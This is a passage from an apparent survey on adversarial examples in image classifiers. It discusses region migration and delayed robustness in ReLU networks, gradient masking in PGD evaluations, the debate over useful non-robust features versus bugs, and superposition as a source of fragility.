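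As the region boundaries moved away from the data, local complexity around random points fell too, so the boundaries must have been gathering somewhere that the random points did not sample. Exact maps of two-dimensional slices through the MNIST networks showed them collecting around the decision boundary, a movement that Humayun and colleagues call region migration. In one network, after 95,381 steps, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

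The slopes were also steepest near the decision boundary. The network's output had become simple around the data and changed sharply between classes. This uses a limited number of linear pieces efficiently, since a classifier's output needs to bend most where the class changes. Humayun and colleagues say they cannot explain why the migration happens so late. All their evidence for it comes from networks trained with one optimiser, Adam.

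### What brings delayed robustness forward or holds it back

Humayun and colleagues also changed the training conditions to see whether delayed robustness would appear sooner or later. Varying weight decay gave mixed results. The other changes had the following effects.

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
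| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Randomly labelled training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | absent or much later |

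Training on more correctly labelled digits made region migration happen earlier, while training on more randomly labelled digits delayed it by prolonging the phase in which local complexity rises. A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual images. It seems plausible, then, that region boundaries crowd around the data because memorising images requires them there, and that they can move away once there is less to memorise.

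Batch normalisation has a more direct connection with region boundaries. For each unit in a layer, it takes the weighted sum w·v over a batch of inputs v, subtracts the batch mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. Ignoring any later shift, the unit then switches on the hyperplane w·v = μ. The distance from an input to that hyperplane is |w·v − μ| / ‖w‖, so

average squared distance over the batch = σ² / ‖w‖²

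The mean minimises the average squared deviation, so with w fixed, no other position of the hyperplane would be closer to the batch by this measure. In the smaller convolutional network, adding batch normalisation raised local complexity, removed its initial fall and weakened its final one. Accuracy on attacked images also no longer rose late in training. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

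This argument is exact only at the start of training. Batch normalisation also multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β, which moves the hyperplane to w·v = μ − βσ/γ, so training can push it away from the data again. The distances are measured in the layer's own input space, which for deeper layers is not pixel space. Batch normalisation also changes much else about training, including the scale of the activations, so its effect on robustness may not come from where it puts the region boundaries.

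Most high-performing convolutional networks use batch normalisation. If the result is right, it would explain why delayed robustness had gone unnoticed.

### One region, one circuit

Humayun and colleagues connect regions with circuits, the subgraphs of units and weights that mechanistic interpretability researchers study to learn how a network computes its answers. Within a linear region the same units are on for every input, so the network uses one subgraph, consisting of those units and their connections. Crossing into a neighbouring region switches one unit on or off, as Humayun and colleagues explain on their project page. In the two-unit network used earlier, f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1, the quadrant where both inputs are positive uses both units, and each quadrant next to it uses one.

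On this view, local complexity measures how many different circuits operate near an image, and region migration leaves large groups of inputs sharing a single circuit. The migration was strongest in deeper layers, whose units can switch in more localised parts of the input space. Humayun and colleagues compare it with the "cleanup" phase that interpretability researchers have described late in grokking.

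The correspondence follows from how ReLU networks work, but it relies on a broad definition of a circuit. The active subgraph includes every unit that is on, even one with a negligible effect on the output. Two regions that differ only in such a unit count as two circuits, although an interpretability researcher would see one computation. A single active subgraph can also contain several computations that a researcher would want to separate, such as one that responds to fur and another that responds to ears. Having fewer active subgraphs near the data therefore does not imply a simpler mechanism in the interpretability sense.

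### Local complexity as a density

Patel and Montúfar set out to explain these findings mathematically, for fully connected ReLU networks with a single output. They treat each unit as having a threshold b_i that its weighted input z_i(x) must exceed for the unit to switch on. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every threshold, which blurs the position of each region boundary, and define the density of region boundaries at x as

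f(x) = limit as ε → 0 of E[ area of region boundaries within ε of x ] / (volume of the ball of radius ε)

Here E is the average over the noise, and "area" means volume in one dimension fewer than the input space. Local complexity, LC, is the average of f(x) over the data distribution, which must have a density and a bounded range. Their Theorem 2 turns it into a sum over units that a computer can estimate:

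LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)) · 1_i(x) ]

The average now runs over the data as well as the noise. Here ρ_i is the probability density of the noisy threshold, and 1_i(x) equals 1 if a path of active units connects unit i to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit therefore adds a lot to local complexity if typical inputs bring it close to its threshold, its input changes quickly there, and switching it would affect the output.

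For example, a unit with a single input, z = 2x, a threshold of 1 and σ = 0.05 switches at x = 0.5, where the density is 2ρ(1), or about 16. At x = 0.6, z is four standard deviations above the threshold and the density is about 0.005.

The two versions of local complexity can change differently, because the count by Humayun and colleagues depends only on where the region boundaries are, whereas this density also depends on the size of the weights. Suppose the unit's weight and threshold both shrink by a factor of 100, so that z = 0.02x and the threshold is 0.01. The unit still switches at x = 0.5, but the same noise now moves that point 100 times as far, and the density there falls from 16 to 0.16. The density can therefore drop because the weights have shrunk, even if no region boundary has moved.

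### From fewer region boundaries to smaller gradients

The link to robustness goes through what Patel and Montúfar call total variation, TV, the average length of the gradient of the network's output over the data and the noise. By the chain rule, that gradient combines the gradients of the units in any chosen layer. If the layers after layer l can amplify a change by a factor of at most C_l, then

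‖∇N(x)‖ ≤ C_l · Σ ‖∇z_i(x)‖, summed over the units in layer l

where N is the network's output. Adding this up over all L layers bounds the total variation by the sum of all the units' gradients. Theorem 2 in turn implies that large unit gradients mean high local complexity, apart from some correction terms. Combining the two gives Theorem 7, which can be written as

TV ≤ C / (L·c) · (LC + e)

where C is the largest of the C_l, c is a constant that depends on the noise, and e collects the corrections. Low local complexity therefore forces the average gradient to be small only if C does not grow.

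In practice C can grow. Patel and Montúfar trained four-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images, much as Humayun and colleagues had done, and saw local complexity fall late in training while accuracy on attacked images rose. This is a replication by a separate group, though on the easiest of the original datasets. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, total variation fell too. With weights of the usual size, total variation rose sharply late in training although local complexity was falling. Patel and Montúfar attribute the rise to a larger C, so the theorem still held. But total variation was meant to explain robustness, and here it rose while robustness improved.

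This can happen because the distance to a boundary depends on the score as well as the slope, so a steeper slope doesn't bring the boundary closer if the scores grow faster. Total variation can therefore indicate robustness only when compared with the size of the scores.

Proposition 6 makes that comparison, but only for a network with a one-dimensional input. Let the decision boundary be where N(x) = 0, and take a point x̄ with a score above γ. Let c_ε be the lowest value of the data density within ε of x̄. If TV ≤ c_ε·γ, there is no adversarial example within ε of x̄. If there were one, the score would fall from above γ at x̄ to below zero at the adversarial example, so the absolute slope integrated over the interval between them would exceed γ. The density is at least c_ε throughout that interval, so TV would exceed c_ε·γ.

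The argument fails in higher dimensions, because a path to an adversarial example then takes up almost none of the surrounding volume. Suppose the score is 1 everywhere except in a dent, a ball of radius δ where it drops steadily to −1 at the centre. The slope inside the ball is 2/δ and the ball's volume in n dimensions is proportional to δⁿ, so the dent adds total variation proportional to δⁿ⁻¹. This amount is fixed for n = 1 but shrinks to zero with δ for n = 2, and for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is negligible even if the dent is fairly wide. An image network could therefore have almost no total variation and still have an adversarial example next to every image.

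The density assumption is a further obstacle. Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, point out that theorems about linear regions often assume data that fill a volume of the input space, whereas real images lie on or near a data manifold. Almost every perturbation moves an image off the manifold to points where the density is practically zero. This makes c_ε practically zero too, so only a nearly constant network could satisfy the condition.

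### Did the networks become robust?

The theory thus doesn't establish that fewer region boundaries near images make a network robust, so the claim depends on the experiments. These used PGD with L-infinity limits from 0.03 to 0.20 and steps of 0.0156. The attack took 100 steps on MNIST but only ten on the other image datasets. Ten steps can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot use the full limit of 0.16 or 0.20. The shortfall is trivial at 0.16 and about a fifth of the limit at 0.20. Even at 0.13, such an attack needs nine steps to reach the limit, which leaves at most one to refine the perturbation.

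Possible gradient masking is a bigger problem than the short reach, because 0.156 is already about five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, even the smallest limit of 0.03 is close to the standard 8/255. At 8/255, the best of the 98 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's collection still loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 with no adversarial training that loses almost none would be a remarkable exception. A network with low clean accuracy has less to lose, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes gradient masking a serious alternative explanation.

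The training conditions also make masking more likely. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so without weight decay, training tends to keep raising the class scores long after every training image is classified correctly. Croce and Hein showed that large scores alone can make PGD fail. Region migration may add to the problem by flattening the network's output around the data. Patel and Montúfar note that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples and present this as a reason to expect robustness, but the attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist.

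A one-dimensional network shows that region migration can produce this result by itself. Let

f(x) = [ReLU(x + k) − ReLU(x − k)] / k − 1

with data points at −1 and 1 and the sign of f as the class. The output is −1 to the left of −k, 1 to the right of k, and a straight line in between. The region boundaries are at −k and k, and the decision boundary is at 0 for every k. For k = 1.1, each data point is 0.1 from a region boundary, and PGD with a limit of 1.2 easily crosses zero. For k = 0.1, the region boundaries have moved to within 0.1 of the decision boundary. The gradient at both data points is now zero, and PGD doesn't move. Measured accuracy under attack has risen from 0 to 100%, although the network gives the same class to every input as before. A random start would reveal the problem in only about one run in eight.

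Proposition 6 correctly gives no guarantee in this example, because no data lie between the two classes and c_ε is therefore zero. Real networks are not this flat, and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient can still guide it if the signs are right. The example still shows why we cannot tell from a PGD result whether region migration has moved the decision boundary away from the data or only hidden it from the attack.

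AutoAttack could help separate them, since it includes a loss that ignores the scale of the scores and an attack that needs no gradients. Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, but they show this only for a run with delayed generalisation, where accuracy on clean test images also rises late. Robust accuracy could have risen there just because the network was getting more clean images right. The important test would be to run AutoAttack on the late CIFAR-10 networks, whose clean accuracy had already levelled off.

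The batch normalisation result is consistent with two explanations. Batch normalisation may prevent robustness by keeping region boundaries near the data. Or it may keep activations in a moderate range, so that gradients stay informative and PGD continues to find adversarial examples that would exist even without batch normalisation.

### Later evidence

Recent measurements support region migration more than they support its link to robustness. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) derives the expected number of unit switches along a straight line through a randomly initialised network. On a small dataset of breast-cancer cases, the formula accurately predicted the counts before training. After training, lines between two cases of the same class had fewer switches, and lines between cases of different classes had more. Region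 migration would produce this pattern, because a line between classes has to cross the decision boundary if the network classifies both ends correctly.

On two-dimensional toy data, *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) found that networks used more regions as training went on, and that success depended on how the regions were arranged as well as on their number. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) now explain delayed robustness mainly by the direction of the network's gradients, and they connect this direction to region migration.

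A low region count is not a reliable sign of a good network either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. Regions were counted on a two-dimensional slice through three images. On MNIST, a network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy, while the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the SimCLR network had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy, while the ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy.

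Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that fewer regions should help robustness, but they ran no attacks to test this. They also removed the component that stops another self-supervised method from collapsing, that is, from giving nearly the same representation to every image. Within about 150 steps, the network had only around 5% as many regions as at the start. Small perturbations would hardly affect such a network, but it would be useless as a classifier. Local complexity therefore has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

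Other results contradict the idea that long training generally leads to robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using the Cora and CiteSeer datasets. Training for more epochs made these networks more vulnerable, as the paper's theoretical bound had predicted, and the paper recommends stopping early. Attacks on graphs differ from attacks on pixels, so these results limit how widely the claim applies but don't refute it for images.

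*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) considers artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. It proves that ordinary training, after a number of steps polynomial in the data's dimension, gives a network that has learned the non-robust features. This network classifies clean data almost perfectly but fails on almost every perturbed input. The theorem doesn't rule out that robustness improves with further training, but the network it describes has long since fitted its training data and is fragile because of the features it uses.

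All the evidence that region boundaries explain delayed robustness comes from observing that local complexity and accuracy under attack change together. Weights, class scores and internal features change over the same thousands of steps, so they could be responsible instead. Varying width, training data or batch normalisation does not isolate the effect of the boundaries, because these choices also affect the weights, scores and features.

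Wei and colleagues proposed a penalty that comes closer to a controlled test. It adds the average size of the units' inputs to the training loss, which pulls region boundaries towards the data, and its strength decreases during training. The penalty increased the number of regions on toy data and left final accuracy on ImageNet the same or slightly higher. If crowded region boundaries cause fragility, keeping the penalty at full strength throughout training should lower accuracy under AutoAttack even when clean accuracy is unchanged.

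## Predictive but fragile input patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to the data, rather than to the network as explanations based on tilting, dimples or region boundaries do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns, which people cannot see, along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker then changes the network's answer by reversing the patterns. On this account, the decision boundary lies close to the data because a boundary further away would classify clean images less accurately.

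### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues call it

- useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0
- robustly useful if E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0
- useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

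A useful feature correlates with the class, and a robust one still does so after an attacker has done their worst to every image.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a simple form of the second average for linear features. Let f(x) = a·x / s, where a has length 1 and s is the standard deviation of a·x. An L2 attack of length ε lowers the feature's usefulness by exactly ε/s, so a linear feature is fragile if the data vary little along it. Tanay and Griffin saw boundaries tilt along these same directions, but here the directions can carry real information about the class.

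A two-dimensional example shows how relying on fragile patterns differs from overfitting. Let x1 average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Let x2 be an independent copy at a tenth of the scale, with averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a usefulness of 0.71. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the usefulness of x1 to 0.35 and that of x2 to −2.8. A classifier that uses only x1 is 84% accurate, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from each class average. The most accurate classifier gives x2 ten times the weight of x1 and is 92% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.2 from each class average.

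This boundary is tilted because the tilt improves accuracy on new data, so straightening it lowers accuracy somewhat, as adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general case of two normal distributions. They proved that, for small ε, robust training learns the true averages but overestimates the variances, by the largest proportion where the variance is small. The classifier then gives less weight to directions like x2.

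### Removing the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the data cause adversarial examples, a network trained in the ordinary way on data without them should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by building a "robustified" training set.

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 limit of 0.5, and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each training image x.
2. Start from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
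3. Give the result the label of x.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on the original test set.

The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust network uses for x. Anything left over from the random starting image is unrelated to the label. The control repeats the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
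|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control rules out the image-matching procedure itself as the source of the robustness. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps did not noticeably reduce the 48%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, points out that batch normalisation and the other standard components were still in place. Batch normalisation therefore does not make a network fragile whatever data it is trained on, although it could still contribute.

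Later work found less robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on robust features with self-supervised methods and found that the networks were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Changing the data does affect robustness, but it is much less effective than adversarial training.

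### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment asked whether the perturbations alone can teach a network to classify clean images.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Run PGD for 100 steps with an L2 limit of 0.5 until the network assigns the image to the target class.
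4. Label the attacked image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, almost every training image looks mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "frog". Yet the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

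The lower figures, from the fixed rule, are the better evidence. With random targets, the attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature of the target class, which the new network might learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with random targets, so a substantial part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8%, which is below chance.

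The fixed rule prevents this leakage because all the dogs now carry the label "frog". A network that learned to recognise the shape of a dog would get every clean dog wrong. Ilyas and colleagues tested their network against the shifted labels, and its predictions matched them on only 16.2% of test images. When they used an adversarially trained network to produce the perturbations, the result reversed, with predictions matching the shifted labels on 65.5% of test images and the true labels on 5.8%. A network therefore learns the true classes from perturbations of this size only if they come from a network that relies on fragile patterns.

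### How defenders of geometry answer

This result is hard to explain in purely geometric terms. If an adversarial perturbation only moved an image across a boundary that overfitting had left in an empty part of the input space, it would carry no information about real images of the target class. A network trained on such perturbations should then do no better than chance on clean images.

Shamir and colleagues replied with their dimpled-manifold model. In an example with two classes, cats and guacamole, the first network's boundary runs at height −ε relative to the image manifold near the cats and +ε near the guacamole. The network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat. The attack moves the cats down to −2ε and the guacamole up to +2ε, and the labels are swapped. Training draws the second network's boundary towards these displaced images and then bends it back by ε to separate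 them. This boundary ends up at −ε near the original cats and +ε near the original guacamole, exactly like the first, so the second network classifies clean images correctly.

The argument depends on that bend in the boundary. A flat boundary at height zero would also separate the second network's training images, with twice the margin, but every clean image would lie on it. The argument therefore requires the boundary to cling to the displaced images first, and there is little evidence that this happens with real photographs. Shamir and colleagues say their account does not necessarily contradict the feature-based one.

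The two accounts differ measurably in whether clean images contain the pattern that an attack adds. In the dimpled model, clean images all have height zero, so the direction of attack carries no information about their class. In the feature-based account, clean images of the target class already contain some of the pattern. Goh looked for such patterns among linear features of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. No single principal direction of the data was both useful and fragile, but a sum of many weak, fragile directions was. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that the smallest perturbations for different images lie mostly in a few shared directions, which they take as a sign that networks rely on simple, brittle features of the dataset.

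A different objection is that the second network merely copies the first. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to 63.1% accuracy. He then labelled the 18,768 training images it misclassified with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these mislabelled but otherwise unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, even without adversarial perturbations.

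One of his examples had nothing predictive to learn, because he assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square. He trained a network to fit them and then attacked it. A new network trained on the mislabelled adversarial examples matched the original labels on 23 of the 32 points. It had partly recovered the first network's decision boundary, as a geometric account would predict, though this is one small case in two dimensions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying a network's features is what they had proposed, since copying useless features would not produce an accurate network. They also pointed to an experiment in which the same kind of copying fails.

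### Adversarial examples without useful features

That experiment comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that fool one network without carrying any pattern that other networks use. Alongside the network f under attack, he trained ten more with the same architecture but different random starting weights. At each step, the attack moves the image in the direction

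−( ∇ₓ L(f, x, target) + average over i of ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, x, y) )

The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the ten other networks predicting the true class y. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attack fooled f on 98.6% of images, nearly as often as PGD. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

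| Perturbations | Accuracy on true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his examples learned to associate the shapes, rather than the perturbations, with the wrong labels. He called such examples bugs. A network has plenty of both features and bugs, and the type of attack determines which it finds. Even ordinary PGD gave a weaker result here than in the original experiment. With the L-infinity limit, the new network predicted the shifted labels more often than the true ones.

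Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values near −1 and 1, a simple linear classifier withstands L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was still robust after one epoch, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels requires steep changes in the network's output, which bring the decision boundary close to the correctly labelled images too.

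Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so removing every bug would still leave networks fragile. This reading of the evidence is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the title of their original paper suggests. It also makes the dispute about what proportion of adversarial examples come from useful features and what proportion from bugs.

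### How many are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportions. For each network, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output probabilities. They then computed

JS_Δ = (distance between the averaged outputs for the original and attacked image) / (typical distance for clean images of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near 1 means the attack has changed the image for the copies as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means the attack works only on the network it was designed for, so it counts as a bug. The table gives the percentage of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. The second row is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low when its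 weights change slightly.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| SAM | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary, robustified images | – | 40.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

For an ordinary network, most of the few PGD attacks that succeed at 1/255 are bugs, but almost none of those that succeed at the standard limit of 8/255 are. The network still has bugs at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image, but PGD tends to find features once the limit is large enough to change them. The percentages therefore reflect PGD's behavior as much as the causes of the network's fragility.

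The measure also counts a weakness shared by all the copies as a feature, on the assumption that it comes from the data. The copies have the same architecture and training, though, so the weakness could come from those instead. A separate test still supports the distinction between features and bugs. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to attacked images, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target class. Of the bugs, 3.9% kept their target class and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

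SAM reduced the number of bugs but did not make the features more robust: the average L2 perturbation needed to change them was 0.38 with or without SAM, and 1.61 after adversarial training. Bugs lay in sharp, narrow dips of the loss, while examples that used features lay in dips about as broad as those around clean images. These results suggest that local geometry may explain the bugs, while predictive patterns may explain most of the adversarial examples that PGD finds at the usual perturbation limits.

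The measure also helps explain why the robustified dataset worked only partly. More than 90% of successful attacks at 8/255 on a network trained on this dataset changed features, so the network must still have been able to learn fragile ones from it. Crawford and colleagues argue that a robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones, which a network can learn separately under ordinary training.

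### Fragile patterns in medical images

The relabelling experiment also works on medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran it on five medical datasets with random targets and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They averaged accuracy over classes so that common diagnoses would not dominate. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured.

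They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on clean images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar changes.

| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% |

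Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% accuracy across the five datasets, while the others kept almost none. Mouton and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns help when new images resemble the training images and hurt when image quality changes, though the pneumonia data were an exception.

Li and colleagues also found that non-robust features that worked well in supervised classification did poorly in self-supervised methods, such as learning to fill in missing parts of an image. Robust features carried over much better, so Li and colleagues regard the non-robust ones as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

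### Why ordinary training picks the fragile patterns

The existence of predictive but fragile patterns does not explain why a network would rely on them rather than on robust patterns that predict the class equally well. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* derives this behavior from assumptions about the data.

An image in its model consists of many patches. Each class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, and all these vectors are orthogonal. Each patch contains either α·u_y or β·v_y, plus noise. The robust feature is much stronger where it appears (α is much larger than β), but the non-robust one appears in so many more patches that the sum of β³ over its patches exceeds the sum of α³ over the robust feature's patches. For example, a cat's ears fill a few patches, while a faint texture may cover the rest. The attack limit ε is about the size of β and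 well below α, so an attacker can replace v_y but not u_y.

The network has two layers and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. Let A and B measure how strongly a unit has learned the robust and the non-robust feature. Early in ordinary training, each step adds approximately

- to A: an amount proportional to A² · Σα³
- to B: an amount proportional to B² · Σβ³

Because growth speeds up with size, a small advantage soon becomes decisive. In the paper's simulation, one patch had α = 2 and fifteen had β = 1, so the two sums were 8 and 15. If A and B start equal and grow continuously by this rule, A has only about doubled by the time B shoots up. The network then classifies its training images correctly, so the loss gradient shrinks and A stays small.

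Adversarial training begins the same way. But once B is large, the attack can cancel the non-robust feature in every patch, and B stops growing. The attack only weakens the robust feature, so A continues to grow until it dominates. The simulation used ε = 1.2, between the two feature strengths, and robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150, then began to rise. The paper proves that the final network classifies almost all images correctly under any perturbation within the limit. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, networks also learned mainly non-robust features in ordinary training, while adversarial training strengthened the robust ones.

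The result depends heavily on the assumption about density. If the simulation had two robust patches and fourteen non-robust ones, the sums would be 16 and 14, and ordinary training should favour the robust feature. The theorem therefore explains why a network prefers fragile patterns when images contain them in the assumed proportion, but not why images would have that proportion. It also covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack.

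Real robust features can belong to several classes, unlike those in the model, which belong to one class each. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that adversarially trained networks first learn many features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In their main run, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. It then fell as the network relied less on shared features, although the network kept improving on the training images. Adversarial training can thus also discard helpful robust features.

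### What the definition leaves open

The account explains why fragile patterns are worth learning, but it does not predict which perturbation will work on a given network, so a researcher still has to run an attack to find one. It also does not cover how the network stores the pattern or why a small change to the input can reverse it inside the network.

A related problem is that the definition classifies a feature by what happens to it under attack, so saying that a network is fragile because it uses non-robust features partly repeats that it is fragile. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct another that takes the same values on all real images but changes sharply very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in this sense.

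Goh found a second flaw. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust feature is predictive. In the earlier example, mixing x1 equally with pure noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.5, and an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers that by about 3.5.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that the relabelling experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on clean images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. A definition that does not refer to attacks would need another basis, perhaps how a network represents features internally, such as the overlap between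 features in superposition.

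## Features that share dimensions and interfere

The superposition account attributes adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. A feature is something the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer reads a feature by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Storing more than m features is called superposition. Some of the directions then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of others, an error called interference.

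Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in a single dimension. If a layer stores f₁ − f₂, the ReLU of this number gives f₁ whenever f₂ is absent, and the ReLU of its negative gives f₂ whenever f₁ is absent, so errors occur only when both are present. When the features are rare enough, this readout recovers almost all of the variance in both, whereas a linear readout can recover at most half.

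### Many small nudges

Elhage and colleagues connected superposition with adversarial examples in 2022. Their toy networks compress a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and rebuild the list with ReLU units. A negative bias in each unit sets a threshold that removes small amounts of interference. This works for ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up to exceed the threshold.

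Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 100 others, and its threshold is 0.25. One neighbour at full strength contributes 0.2, which is below the threshold. But raising all 100 neighbours by 0.0125 contributes 100 × 0.2 × 0.0125 = 0.25, which reaches it. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.125, half of what it would take to raise the feature to its threshold directly.

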